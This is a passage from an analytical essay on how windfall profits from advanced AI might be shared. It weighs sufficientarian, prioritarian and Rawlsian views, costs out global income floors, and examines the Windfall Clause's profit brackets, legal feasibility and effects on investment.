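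The philosopher Paula Casal later distinguished two claims within sufficientarianism, both set out in *Why not More Equality?* The positive thesis is that it is important for people to live above some threshold. The negative thesis is that once they do, certain further requirements of fair distribution, such as equality, no longer apply. Only the negative thesis supports a cutoff, since nearly everyone can accept the positive thesis, including people who want complete equality.

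Even the negative thesis may not justify a complete cutoff. Crisp rejects special priority for the less rich of two comfortable groups, but he does not say that benefits to comfortable people count for nothing. If total well-being still matters above the threshold, the falling marginal value of money is still a reason to move it from a billionaire to someone on a comfortable income. To justify a complete cutoff, a sufficientarian would also have to deny that people have any duty to do this further good, or show that the owner's right to the money outweighs that duty.

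Liam Shields proposes the shift thesis as a weaker alternative to the negative thesis. It holds that once people have enough, there are still reasons to benefit them further, but the rate at which those reasons weaken changes abruptly. Timmer (2021) notes that philosophers usually define sufficientarianism as the positive thesis combined with either the negative thesis or the shift thesis. Shields's view leaves open whether inequality above the threshold is unjust. *Why not More Equality?* describes this as agnosticism, in contrast to Frankfurt's indifference.

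### Just above and just below the line

Suppose the threshold is 100 units of well-being, and one extra unit can go to either a person at 99 or a person at 101. The table uses invented weights to show how much that unit would count under four views, for these two people and for people further from the threshold, at 50 and 200. In Shields's row, the weight of a benefit falls by 0.02 for each unit of well-being below the threshold and by 0.001 for each unit above it.

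| View | Person at 50 | Person at 99 | Person at 101 | Person at 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring as many people as possible up to the line | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Count only gains below the line | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shift thesis: reasons weaken more slowly above the line | 1.99 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Prioritarian: weight is 100 divided by well-being | 1.98 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

If the aim is to bring as many people as possible up to the line, the person at 99 gets the unit, even though the person at 50 is far worse off. Counting every gain below the line avoids that mistake. But a single unit for the person at 99 still outweighs any benefit to the person at 101, however large, although their lives hardly differ. The survey measures described earlier are also too uncertain to show which of the two is below the line.

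Crisp's view has a similar cliff, except that he allows trivial benefits below the line to lose their priority. Shields's view has no cliff if we take his definition exactly. The rate at which reasons to benefit people weaken as they become better off changes abruptly at the line, but the reasons can be almost as strong just above it as just below. In the table, a benefit about 1% larger would be enough to favour the person at 101. This makes the view much more plausible, but it also means that the line no longer marks a point where anyone should stop sharing.

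Prioritarians believe that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, at every level of well-being, so they set no cutoff. They would choose the distribution that maximizes the sum of g(w), where w is each person's well-being and g rises with w at a decreasing rate. This differs from the falling marginal value of money. An extra dollar usually produces less well-being for a richer person, and a prioritarian also gives that well-being less weight because the richer person is already better off. In the leaky-bucket example with half the money lost and η = 1, a prioritarian would therefore continue sharing until the rich person had less than twice as much as the poor one.

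Crisp's wine example is a difficulty for prioritarians. If nobody poorer could use the money, prioritarians would have some reason to tax billionaires to benefit people with hundreds of millions, and few of us would feel that justice demands this. A very large windfall could make that situation common. But the cost of collecting the tax may outweigh that reason, and then prioritarians could agree with Crisp about what to do without needing a threshold.

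Sufficientarians who keep the threshold must say where it is. If they set it at basic needs, they must ignore the difference between someone who can just afford food and rent and someone who owns several houses. If they set it much higher, a person with a comfortable income may take absolute priority over someone slightly richer who could gain far more. The surveys of income and well-being are little help because the plateaus they report differ so much between regions. Some philosophers add more thresholds. *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* considers whether sufficientarians should also accept limitarianism, the view that there is an upper limit to how much anyone should have.

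Rawls's line is easier to defend than an income threshold because it marks a difference in kind. A society that can govern itself no longer needs other societies to build its institutions, however rich those societies are. The line is vague, because institutions improve by degrees and Rawls admits that people may disagree about when a society reaches the target, but it is still meaningful.

### A gain that few people chose

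Rawls never considered a windfall from AI, and neither did Pogge or Tan in their replies to him, so applying their arguments to one is an inference. Suppose the two societies in Rawls's first example, both with an income of 100, save equally and have families of the same size. A firm in one of them develops an AI system that can do most kinds of work, and that country's income doubles in ten years. The two incomes now differ because the other society had no such firm, not because it preferred a quieter life.

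Choices still explain part of the gap. Governments decide whether to fund universities, admit foreign researchers and permit new power stations, and investors decide whether to risk their money. But these choices better explain why only some rich countries have a leading AI firm than why very poor countries have none. Even in a country with such a firm, most citizens had little to do with it. Pogge's point about luck therefore applies much more strongly here than in Rawls's saving example.

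The definition of a windfall further weakens the argument from choice. Equalising incomes in Rawls's example would take away half the reward for saving, but sharing a windfall would leave the reward for effort and risk in place, provided the trigger is high enough.

Rawls's appeal to self-government does not depend on whether countries' own choices made them rich or poor. A country that relies on another's payments may lose some of its independence, especially if the payer can stop them or attach conditions. Rawls warns donors against paternalism for this reason. The argument supports ending supervised aid once a society can manage its own affairs, but it gives much less support for ending payments that a society can refuse or spend as it likes. A country with a permanent legal right to a share would depend less on the payer's goodwill than one that had to prove its need each time.

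Even unconditional money can damage institutions. Rawls cites the historian David Landes, who called the discovery of oil a "monumental misfortune" for the Arab world. A government funded by foreign payments, like one funded by oil, depends less on taxing its citizens and so has less reason to listen to them. Paying citizens directly could reduce this danger without ending the payments.

Self-government can also be a reason to restart assistance. Rawls says assistance aims to preserve just institutions as well as create them. Suppose foreign AI systems replace most of a country's workers, and its government loses the income tax that pays for courts and schools. A well-ordered society could then become burdened again, so on Rawls's principles a cutoff would have to be reversible. Similarly, the just savings principle would let a society spend most of a windfall now instead of investing it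 to make later generations richer, but only after setting aside enough to keep its institutions running if taxes on wages no longer funded them.

Rawls also accepts that inequality between societies is unjust if it damages relations between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gap so large that peoples can no longer negotiate treaties as equals. Rawls thought this unlikely, because well-ordered peoples would be satisfied with what they had. That assumption would be much harder to defend for a state that controlled the AI systems on which other economies depended than for the industrialising society in his example. The dependent societies might all have decent incomes and sound institutions and still be unable to refuse that state's terms. In that case, the inequality would be unjust under Rawls's own theory, and payments up to an income target would not remedy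 it.

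## What a guaranteed floor would cost, and whether it should rise

A guaranteed income would protect people from poverty, though it would not stop a dominant state from dictating terms to weaker ones. In a much larger economy, it might cost a very small share of output, and Bostrom and colleagues base an argument for sharing on this. They call an aim "resource-satiable" if a limited amount of resources can meet it fully or almost fully. Examples include providing a decent income for every person, protecting wild animals from hardship, and keeping up a community's traditions. They use the term "epsilon-magnanimity" for giving such aims the small share they need, after the symbol mathematicians use for a tiny positive number.

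### From nothing to a little

Suppose an aim costs 10 units a year to meet in full, and partial funding meets a proportional share of it. In an economy of 100 units, giving 0.1% of output meets a hundredth of the aim, 1% meets a tenth and 10% meets all of it. Most of the benefit comes from raising the share from 1% to 10%. If the economy grows to 10,000 units, 0.1% meets the aim in full, and giving more does nothing further for it.

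Bostrom and colleagues conclude that in a very rich world, average generosity matters less than whether anyone with resources gives nothing. They imagine a planner who cares mostly about cheap meat and only slightly about animals. While people are poor, the planner allows factory farming. As incomes rise, cheap meat matters less, and the planner eventually restricts factory farming, which a planner who cared nothing for animals would never do.

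The argument is less clear-cut for income, because more money may always be worth something. Suppose recipients have $1,000 a year each, and 0.1% of all resources would give each another $40,000. They could get either a guaranteed 0.1% or an even chance of 10% or nothing. At η = 2, the guarantee provides 98% of all the utility they could gain, and the gamble about 50%. At η = 1, the gamble is slightly better, but the guarantee is better at any η above about 1.05. So the preference for a guarantee is fairly safe. The suggestion that it hardly matters whether a rich state gives 0.1% or 10% is weaker, because at η = 1, going from 0.1% to 10% adds more utility than the first 0.1% did, though it takes 99 times the resources.

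Bostrom and colleagues give three grounds for epsilon-magnanimity. Many people alive today would prefer such a future, especially those whose modest aims now lose out because money is short. It also hedges against moral error, since anyone who thinks a moral claim might be right can honour it at almost no cost. People who want to be generous, or believe they ought to be, have reason to make a special effort when it costs so little.

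The hedge seems the most useful of the three for persuading a powerful actor, because the actor needs only some doubt about its own values. But all three apply only to aims that nobody would oppose if they took no resources. One group's wish to ban another's religion would not qualify, even if the ban took almost none. The number of aims also matters, because a thousand aims that each took 0.1% of the resources would use them all.

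### The price of $40,000 for everyone

Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy so large that 5% of its output would give every person $40,000 a year and excellent health care. For the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, the income alone would cost $304 trillion a year. If that is 5% of output, total output must be about $6,000 trillion a year.

World output in 2017 was $81 trillion at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion at purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for a dollar buying more in poor countries. The economy would therefore have to grow 50- to 75-fold, which takes about six doublings. Over the past century, output per person doubled roughly every 35 years, and at that rate six doublings would take about 210 years. The economist Robin Hanson expects far faster growth once machines can think as well as people, with the economy doubling every year or even every month.

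For 8.2 billion people, the floor would cost $328 trillion and require about $6.6 quadrillion in output. That is 51 times the $128 trillion in world output that Voronoi reports for 2026 at market exchange rates, and 29 times the $222.8 trillion at PPP in the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026).

At market exchange rates, the growth needed to pay $40,000 a person from 5% of output has fallen from about 75-fold in 2017 to 51-fold now, but much of that fall is due to inflation. By the IMF's growth rates, real output at market exchange rates has risen only about 26% since 2017, while the population has grown by 8%. Matching the 2017 value of $40,000 would now take about $50,000, and the economy would have to be 64 times its present size to pay that from the same share of output.

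A 51-fold increase would take about 160 years at 2.5% annual growth, 41 years at 10%, and 15 years at 30%. Anyone who promises a $40,000 floor to people alive today is assuming growth close to the higher rates.

### What today's output could pay for

Much lower floors are already affordable. The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) sets the line for extreme poverty at $3.00 per person per day. Two higher lines, $4.20 and $8.30, are typical of lower-middle-income and upper-middle-income countries. All three are in 2021 PPP dollars. The IMF's output figures imply that prices have risen by about 20% since 2021, so $3.00 then is about $3.60 now.

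| Floor | Yearly payment in 2026 prices | Cost of paying everyone, as a share of world output | Growth needed to bring the cost down to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 a day | $1,310 | 4.8% | none |
| $4.20 a day | $1,840 | 6.8% | 1.4-fold |
| $8.30 a day | $3,640 | 13% | 2.7-fold |
| $40,000 a year | $40,000 | 147% | 29-fold |

Today, then, 5% of world output would pay everyone just enough to reach the extreme poverty line.

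Topping up the lowest incomes to $3 a day would cost far less than paying everyone. About 808 million people lived on less than $3 a day in 2025, according to Sherwood News. Lifting them all to that level would take only 0.5% of world output even if they had no income, and most of them have some. A single firm with profits of 1% of world output could fund that, but not payments to everyone.

A top-up shrinks as its recipient earns more. If it falls by a dollar for every dollar earned, nobody below the line gains from taking a badly paid job. Someone also has to check incomes, which is hard where most people farm or trade for cash. A universal payment avoids both problems, and governments can recover part of it from better-off people through tax. If AI left most people without paid work, the choice between a top-up and a universal payment would matter much less, since nearly everyone would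 need the full amount.

### Fixed floors and floors that move

An absolute poverty line marks the same standard of living however much other people earn. A relative line moves with incomes and is usually set as a share of the median, the income that half the population exceeds.

The $3.00 line is meant to be absolute. The World Bank based it on the median of 23 low-income countries' national poverty lines, converted at 2021 PPP. The median was Burkina Faso's line, $3.04, which the Bank rounded down. The previous line, $2.15, was based on the lines of 28 countries and 2017 prices.

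The new line is about 40% higher than the old one, and inflation explains only part of the rise (Our World in Data, 2025). Poor countries had also improved their household surveys. Better surveys find more consumption, which raises poverty lines based on the cost of basic needs. The higher line, together with new prices and new survey data, especially from India, raised the estimated number of extremely poor people in 2022 from 713 million to 838 million, although their lives had not changed. An AI firm that had signed a contract in 2024 to bring everyone up to the World Bank's line would have owed a good deal more a year later.

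The Bank is best known for its fixed $3.00 line, which it describes as "an extremely low bar", but it also publishes a "societal" line that moves with each country's income. Its higher lines rose partly because countries had grown richer and expected more.

The gap between a fixed and a relative floor widens quickly as the economy grows. The table starts from the $3.00 line and holds population and prices constant. The relative floor is 4.8% of average output per person.

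| World output, compared with 2026 | Fixed floor: yearly payment | Fixed floor: share of output | Relative floor: yearly payment | Relative floor: share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | $1,310 | 4.8% | $1,310 | 4.8% |
| 2 times | $1,310 | 2.4% | $2,620 | 4.8% |
| 10 times | $1,310 | 0.5% | $13,100 | 4.8% |
| 50 times | $1,310 | 0.1% | $65,500 | 4.8% |

After fiftyfold growth, average output per person would be nearly $1.4 million a year, and someone living on the fixed floor would get about a thousandth of that. The floor would still buy the food, clothing and shelter it buys today, but it would not cover whatever else people had come to need to take part in society, or any medicines invented in the meantime.

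The leaky-bucket calculation supports the relative floor, because it stops transfers at a given ratio of rich to poor incomes, so the floor rises with the economy. A sufficientarian could defend the fixed floor, which a firm or state that expects rapid growth can also promise at very little cost. A compromise would be to let the floor rise more slowly than output. If it grew with the square root of output, fiftyfold growth would raise the payment about sevenfold, to $9,300, while its cost would fall to 0.7% of output.

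Linking the floor to median income, the way many poverty lines are set, could fail badly in an AI economy. If the gains went to a few owners, average income could double while the median stayed the same, and the floor would not rise. Worse, if most people had no income except the floor, the floor would be the median, and a rule that set each year's floor at half of last year's median would halve the payment every year. Linking the floor to output per person avoids both problems.

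### Cheaper goods and dearer land

The value of a floor set in dollars depends on what those dollars can buy. Yelizarova argues in *The Missing Institution* that AI could make goods so cheap that payments well below the scale of today's welfare systems would buy a lot. She also warns that cheaper goods do not help people whose incomes fall faster than prices. If prices fall by half and a worker's pay falls by 80%, the worker can buy only 40% as much as before.

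Prices will probably not all fall together. AI can make software and perhaps medicines cheaper, but it can't make more land in the places where people want to live. Suppose rents rise by 50% while everything else becomes 50% cheaper. The cost of living then falls by 25% for an average household that spends a quarter of its budget on rent, but stays the same for a poor household that spends half. If officials adjusted the floor by the average household's costs, they would cut the payment by a quarter, and the poor household would be a quarter worse off.

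The remedy is to base the adjustment on what poor households buy, and to calculate it separately for each area if rents differ widely. That protects recipients but can increase the cost, because higher payments can push rents up again where no more housing is available. Taxing land could recover some of this money from landowners without reducing the supply of land.

### More claimants

The cost of a floor also grows with the number of people entitled to it. The human population grows slowly, and planners can foresee its growth. Digital minds, AI systems whose welfare might matter morally, could also have a claim to support. Bostrom and colleagues think it quite unclear how sophisticated an artificial agent can become before it has morally relevant feelings. If some digital minds do have a claim, the number entitled to the floor could rise much faster, because their owners could copy them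 quickly and cheaply. A thousand digital minds that doubled in number every month would outnumber humanity in less than two years.

In rich countries, people may have as many children as they can, and the state supports children whose parents can't. Bostrom and colleagues argue that this system would soon collapse if people could create unlimited numbers of digital children. Without some control, average incomes could fall to bare subsistence. They suggest that anyone creating a new mind should first set aside enough money to give it an adequate life without further transfers. Society could also allow some new minds without this money set aside, as long as the population grew no faster than the economy.

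The sum required depends heavily on whether the floor rises. At a 4% return above inflation, a fixed income of $40,000 a year takes an endowment of $1 million. If the income has to rise by 3% a year, it takes $4 million. If it has to rise as fast as the return, no finite endowment is enough.

Digital minds would also make a floor harder to define. A mind running a thousand times faster than a human brain would experience a thousand years for each calendar year, so $40,000 a year would come to $40 for each year it experienced. It might need no food or housing, but it would need computing power. Bostrom and colleagues mention a voting system in which people split their voting rights with any new being they create. Applied to a windfall, the same rule would stop people from copying themselves to collect more, but each new mind would start life with a smaller share.

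### Payment for a risk nobody agreed to

A floor is meant to meet people's needs. Some arguments for sharing a windfall don't depend on need, and they can support payments well above what anyone requires to live decently. They also apply whether or not extra wealth eventually loses all its value.

One argument concerns risk. Bostrom and colleagues ask us to imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If building superintelligence carries some chance of killing everyone, she shares that risk without having been asked, so they argue that fairness requires giving her a matching share of the benefits if things go well. They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the chance of harm, particularly when they could not be compensated for the harm itself, as would be the case with extinction.

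Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, which makes forty more years worth $10 million. Fair compensation for a 1% chance of death would then be $100,000. Paying that to 8.2 billion people would cost $820 trillion, more than six years of world output. For a 0.1% risk, the total would be $82 trillion. These are one-time payments, and they apply the American value to everyone's life. Scaling the value to each person's own consumption would greatly reduce the total, but the rich would then receive the most, which fits poorly with an argument from fairness.

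Developers could reply that the girl may also gain from AI through better medicine, and that this should count towards what they owe her. Bostrom and colleagues leave room for this reply, warning that charging people for the risks they impose while ignoring the benefits they create for others could discourage useful experiments and do more harm than ignoring both. But free benefits would count only if they reached her, and a drug too expensive for her village would not reach her.

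Fair compensation for the danger people faced can far exceed a decent income, but once they have received it, this argument gives them no claim on later profits. It also mainly covers people alive during the dangerous period, so digital minds created afterwards would need a different basis for a claim.

### Insurance before the winner is known

Nobody yet knows who will profit most from advanced AI. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules without knowing their own place in society. Since most people would rather have a moderate income for certain than a small chance of a fortune, they would gain on average from agreeing now to share later.

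Suppose ten countries each have an income of 100, and one of them, chosen at random, will gain another 900. At η = 1, each country's prospects are as good as a certain income of 126. If the countries agree that the winner will guarantee each of the others 110, that figure rises to 136. If they agree to pool the gain, each gets 190. So if sharing costs nothing, the insurance argument supports an equal division rather than just a floor.

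The bargain depends on countries being uncertain about who will win. A country with more than about a 28% chance of winning would refuse an equal split at η = 1, and one with more than 53% would refuse at η = 2. The leading AI companies in 2026 are American, so the United States may already have good enough odds to refuse, and a poor country with no AI industry has little to offer in return. The country most likely to win might still accept a deal that left it a larger share. Calling this unfair to poor countries is a moral argument rather than a bargaining one, because it relies on Rawls's version of the veil, in which people set aside what they know about their own chances.

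Investors can buy some of this insurance by holding shares in many companies. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that this protects people well enough, because many promising firms are private, a country can't quickly move out of its main industry, and much of a winner's growth may be over by the time it is obvious. Anthropic's stock market listing has removed one of these barriers, but only for people with savings to invest.

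### Promises and political stability

In a discussion of *AI Benefits Post 2*, part of a blog series on how AI developers should plan to benefit the world, O'Keefe agreed that it is important that money does more good for the poor, but gave other reasons to share AI's benefits widely. He was answering a criticism sometimes made of concern for equality, that it only restates the point about money. He argued that many AI researchers and organisations have endorsed the Asilomar Principles, a set of guidelines under which AI should "benefit and empower as many people as possible", and that to earn trust they should keep that commitment unless they find and announce compelling reasons not to. He added that people also value equality for its own sake.

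O'Keefe's remaining reason is prudence. If rich countries get nothing, their governments may turn against the developer, and the world may become less stable. He therefore thought some benefits should go to rich people and countries, even though the same money would buy more years of healthy life elsewhere. A commenter objected that someone who wants to avoid trouble with governments should pay swing voters, not the neediest. O'Keefe replied that a developer might let governments make some of the decisions, which would have a similar or stronger effect.

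As the objection shows, the argument from stability supports giving money to people who can cause trouble, and the poorest usually can't. The argument also weakens as automated security makes rulers and firms less dependent on public support, so it may fail just when wealth is most concentrated. Keeping promises is a firmer reason to share the gains, though a promise to benefit as many people as possible gives little guidance on how much each person should get.

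O'Keefe liked the aim of spending money wherever it bought the most health, but he was also uneasy about a very powerful developer deciding alone to do so. Equal payments to everyone do less good per dollar, but they leave less to the judgement of whoever controls the money.

### A global dividend

Yelizarova, a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, proposes regular payments to individuals across the world. Her main argument is that everyone has a legitimate claim to part of the proceeds from AI, because developers built their systems on public data, shared infrastructure and knowledge that people accumulated over centuries. She also suggests that the public could grant AI companies broad exemptions from copyright law in exchange for a living income.

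One form of the proposal is a fund that would hold and invest part of the surplus from AI on behalf of all humanity. It could begin by paying for an income floor in the poorest communities, then raise the floor and extend it to more people as the fund grew. Starting this way would direct the first payments to the people they would help most, and it would let administrators build a payment system before the largest gains arrived.

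Existing dividends differ mainly in how secure they are. Alaska pays each resident about $1,000 to $2,000 a year from oil revenue, but the state can cut or suspend the payment in a budget crisis. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue, and tribal law protects their entitlement. Children's shares stay in trust until the children are adults. After the Soviet collapse, Russia gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many who needed cash sold them cheaply to brokers. Yelizarova concludes that people must understand and trust such a scheme before there is much wealth to capture. Making the claims unsellable, as Alaska's dividend and state pensions usually are, would protect people more directly.

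Paying for the floor is the hardest part. Yelizarova considers a voluntary promise to share profits too weak by itself, because firms can shift, hide or reinvest their profits. Her alternatives are shares in AI companies, taxes on AI-driven gains, and a fee for access to advanced AI, charged to firms that automate away much of their workforce. She admits that each has problems. The fee would work only if rival AI developers all insisted on it, and governments are reluctant to tax powerful domestic industries for the benefit of foreigners.

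At recent valuations, Anthropic and OpenAI are together worth about $3.45 trillion. A global fund that owned both companies outright and earned 4% a year on them could pay out $138 billion annually. Divided equally, that would give each person in the world $17 a year. If it went only to the 808 million poorest, each would get about 47 cents a day, which would buy more where they live than in the United States. To pay everyone the $3.00 floor at the same return, the fund would need about $270 trillion at PPP, more than the world produces in a year. The present value of AI companies could therefore come close to supporting a floor only if payments started with the poorest.

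## Profit levels at which developers begin to share

AI companies are not yet worth enough to pay for a basic minimum for everyone, but their future profits might be enough. O'Keefe and colleagues designed the Windfall Clause for that case. A firm signs this contract while extreme profits still seem unlikely, and is then bound to donate part of them if it earns them. Separate bodies, called distributors, spend the money for the benefit of humanity.

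### The Windfall Function

The contract needs a schedule that says how much a firm owes at each level of profit. O'Keefe and colleagues call this the Windfall Function and offer one version as an illustration, not as a firm proposal. It works like an income tax, with a higher rate in each bracket that applies only to the profit within that bracket. Let p be a firm's yearly profit before income tax, as a percentage of gross world product, and let D be the donation it owes, in the same units. Then

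D = 0, if p is 0.1 or less;

D = 0.01 × (p − 0.1), if p is between 0.1 and 1;

D = 0.009 + 0.2 × (p − 1), if p is between 1 and 10;

D = 1.809 + 0.5 × (p − 10), if p is above 10.

A firm with profits of 2% of gross world product owes nothing on the first 0.1%, then 1% of the next 0.9% and 20% of the last 1%. That comes to 0.209% of gross world product (0.009% + 0.2%), or about a tenth of its profits. The table converts the function into dollars, using world output of $128 trillion.

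| Yearly profit | Share of gross world product | Donation | Share of profit donated |
|---|---|---|---|
| $128 billion | 0.1% | $0 | 0% |
| $1.28 trillion | 1% | $11.5 billion | 0.9% |
| $2.56 trillion | 2% | $268 billion | 10.5% |
| $12.8 trillion | 10% | $2.32 trillion | 18.1% |
| $64 trillion | 50% | $27.9 trillion | 43.6% |

The 1% rate is about what a typical large American company already gives to charity. The 20% rate is slightly below the usual corporate tax rate, so a firm with a windfall would in effect pay a second corporate tax.

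### What the largest firms would owe now

When O'Keefe and colleagues applied the function to 2018 profits, only the state oil company Saudi Aramco had passed the first bracket. Apple, the most profitable technology company, earned about 0.06% of gross world product and would have owed nothing.

The chipmaker Nvidia has passed it too. It made a net profit of $65.3 billion in the three months to 25 October, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Four such quarters would total $261 billion, or about 0.2% of gross world product. If Nvidia had signed the clause, it would owe 1% of the $133 billion above the first bracket, about $1.3 billion a year. The clause applies to profit before tax, so the amount would be slightly higher. By comparison, Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders in that quarter.

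Apple may also have passed the threshold, judging by its share price. Anthropic has not, and at its third-quarter rate of revenue it would owe nothing even if all of that revenue were profit.

Nvidia would still have to earn nearly five times as much to reach the 20% bracket. A clause signed only by AI developers could also miss much of the money. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote the clause for firms that build or use AI systems capable of earning a windfall, but Nvidia, which sells chips to those firms, has made the largest profits so far.

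### Brackets instead of a single threshold

A single threshold would be simpler, but it could leave a firm worse off for earning more. Suppose a firm owed 20% of all its profit once that profit reached 1% of gross world product. A firm that earned just under $1.28 trillion would owe nothing, and one that earned a dollar more would owe $256 billion. The firm would have to earn $1.6 trillion to keep as much as it would have kept just below the threshold. If its profit fell between $1.28 trillion and $1.6 trillion, it would do better to waste money or hide profit than to report it all.

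With brackets, crossing a threshold raises only the rate on profits above it, so the total a firm owes rises smoothly. Once a firm's profits pass 1% of gross world product, it owes 20 cents on the next dollar instead of one cent. Since no rate exceeds 50%, a firm always keeps at least 50 cents of any further dollar and never gains by earning less.

### Why the brackets move with world output

O'Keefe and colleagues tie the brackets to world output because a profit that looks like a windfall today might be ordinary in a much larger economy. A firm with a profit of $5 trillion would owe about $756 billion today. If the world economy were ten times its present size, the firm would owe $37 billion, because the same profit would fall in the 1% bracket.

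Tying the profit threshold to the size of the economy makes sense if the aim is to limit how large one firm becomes relative to everyone else, but less sense if the aim is to fund a fixed minimum standard of living, because people's basic needs do not shrink when the economy grows.

The amount owed also depends on how many firms share the profits. One firm with profits equal to 9% of gross world product would owe 1.609% of gross world product. Ten independent firms with the same total profit, 0.9% each, would together owe 0.08%, about a twentieth as much. O'Keefe and colleagues would count the profits of subsidiaries together, which stops a firm from owing less by splitting itself up, but this doesn't help when real rivals divide the market. Competition might lower prices enough to make up for the smaller payments. If it didn't, the clause would collect little from a very profitable industry.

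O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a company's market value as one promising alternative to profit, because managers cannot push the share price down without upsetting shareholders. But a firm might then owe money before it had any profit. Anthropic's value of about $2.2 trillion is 1.7% of gross world product. If the same brackets applied to that value, the company would owe about $196 billion this year, nearly three times its yearly revenue. Paying in new shares, which O'Keefe and colleagues also mention, would avoid the shortage of cash.

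### A trigger without a cutoff

A firm must begin sharing when its annual profits reach 0.1% of gross world product. The duty lapses in any year when profits fall below that level and resumes when they reach it again, however much the firm has already paid and however rich the recipients have become. The profit a firm can keep is not capped, since it keeps at least half of every additional dollar.

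O'Keefe and colleagues say little to defend having no cutoff, but it fits their aims. They want to relieve poverty and help people who lose their jobs, and both aims could eventually be met. But they also worry that the owners of AI firms would gain too much political and cultural influence, and that worry would remain after everyone had a decent income.

A cutoff at a modest target would also not change what a firm owed until its profits were enormous. Lifting the world's poorest 808 million people to $3 a day would cost at most 0.5% of gross world product, and a firm would owe that much only when its profits reached about 3.5% of gross world product. Paying everyone $3 a day would cost 4.8%, which a single firm would owe at profits of roughly 16%.

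The duty could also end if a fair global tax replaced the clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively suggest so that firms do not pay twice. Under their proposal, an independent body would judge whether a particular tax qualifies, and a national tax that left out the rest of the world would not qualify. Sharing would continue under the tax after the contract ended. They prefer to start with a contract because it needs the consent of a few firms rather than many governments, and because its benefits can cross borders.

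### What the promise costs a firm

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge a firm's promise to share windfall profits by its expected cost on the day the firm signs. The directors of an American company must act in its interest, which seems to rule out giving away hundreds of billions of dollars. Many large companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts allow "reasonable" gifts and use the federal limit on tax-deductible donations, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. A firm with profits of 2% of gross world product would already have to give more than that. But the share options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005 were reasonable pay at the time, even though he later gained more than $5.3 billion from them. Investors had recently valued the company at $100 million, and nobody knew it would grow so much.

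To estimate the expected cost of the promise, O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, in a $268 trillion economy. At that profit, it would owe $488 billion a year. Discounting at 10% a year, they put the expected cost at about $649 million in 2010 dollars, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They discount by multiplying by 0.9 for each year. The usual method, dividing by 1.1, gives about $1.1 billion, which is still small for a large company.

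The expected cost depends heavily on how likely the profits are and when they start. With a 10% chance of the same profits starting ten years from now, it would be about $207 billion. A court would find it much harder to call that a modest gift, and a board would have far more reason to refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues recognised that the clause becomes harder to sign as a windfall becomes more likely.

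### Does the trigger come too late?

In *Predistribution over Redistribution*, Saffron Huang and Sam Manning object that the clause takes effect only after wealth has become extremely concentrated. They prefer predistribution, which means spreading the sources of income widely beforehand so that there is less inequality to correct. They calculate that a firm with profits of 10% of gross world product would donate about 1.81% of those profits, but the correct figure is 1.81% of gross world product, or about 18% of the firm's profits. Their objection does not depend on this figure, because a firm that size might be able to ignore its promise.

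A later essay, *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, makes the same point about universal basic income. By the time voters demand large transfers, AI firms may be strong enough to avoid paying, and people without work may have little left to bargain with. The essay cites the GI Bill of 1944, which gave American veterans education, mortgages and business loans, as a model of acting early. For AI, it suggests training, cheaper access in poor countries, public computing power and funds that give citizens a share in AI companies.

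Huang and Manning also expect governments to step in before any firm reaches the 20% bracket. The Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, had revenue of less than 2% of US GDP at its peak in the 1970s, and the government broke it up. This expectation is hard to reconcile with their fear that such firms will be too powerful to tax. A government that can break up a company can probably also make it honour a contract. If governments lose that power, the clause fails, but a public right to computing power or a citizens' fund might fail too.

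A commitment that takes effect only at very high profits is hard to enforce, and the 1% bracket only partly solves this problem. O'Keefe and colleagues included it so that a firm would get used to paying while the sums were small. Early payments would also make it harder for the firm to claim in court that it had never meant to be bound, and would give distributors time to organise. But they would raise very little money. A more direct remedy would be to start the 20% rate at 0.1% of gross world product. Nvidia would then owe about $27 billion a year instead of $1.3 billion, but few profitable firms would sign such a commitment voluntarily.

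Predistribution also has a timing problem. Training helps people only while employers still need them, and Korinek and Lockwood note that steering technology towards helping workers stops being effective once labour has lost most of its value. But people who no longer work could still own AI assets, as Huang and Manning say. The best part of their case therefore supports giving people shares early, which would require no profit trigger.

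### Would it discourage investment?

A firm in the 20% bracket pays that rate on the profit from each new project, including projects that earn no more than investors require. Suppose a data centre costs 100 and earns 15 a year before tax. A 21% corporate tax leaves about 11.9. If the clause takes another 20% of the pre-tax profit, 8.9 is left, or 4.4 for a firm in the top bracket. Investors who require a return of 10 would fund the data centre without the clause but not with it. The public would lose whatever cheaper services or new medicines the data centre might have produced.

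O'Keefe and colleagues reply that very high profits are so unlikely that they hardly affect a firm's plans today. This reply works well for a start-up looking for its first investors, but poorly for a firm that is already in the 20% bracket and deciding whether to build. They also point out that a firm keeps at least half of its profit and can still invest a great deal, but the projects it drops may still have been worthwhile. Their more persuasive reply is that innovation can harm people who have no say in it, so slowing it down is not always a loss. However, a levy on profit falls just as heavily on a safe project as on a dangerous one.

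A better solution is to change the definition of profit so that the firm subtracts the cost of a new investment in the year it spends the money. The data centre then reduces that year's donation by 20, so it costs the firm 80. Later, the firm donates 3 of the 15 the data centre earns each year, leaving 12. A return of 12 on 80 is 15%, the same as 15 on 100, so the clause no longer affects the decision to build as long as the firm stays in one bracket. Korinek and Lockwood describe a tax that works this way and also gives no deduction for interest. Offsetting losses should be less of a problem for a firm with a windfall, because it has plenty of other profit to set them against. The contract would still need a deadline for donations that reinvestment postponed.

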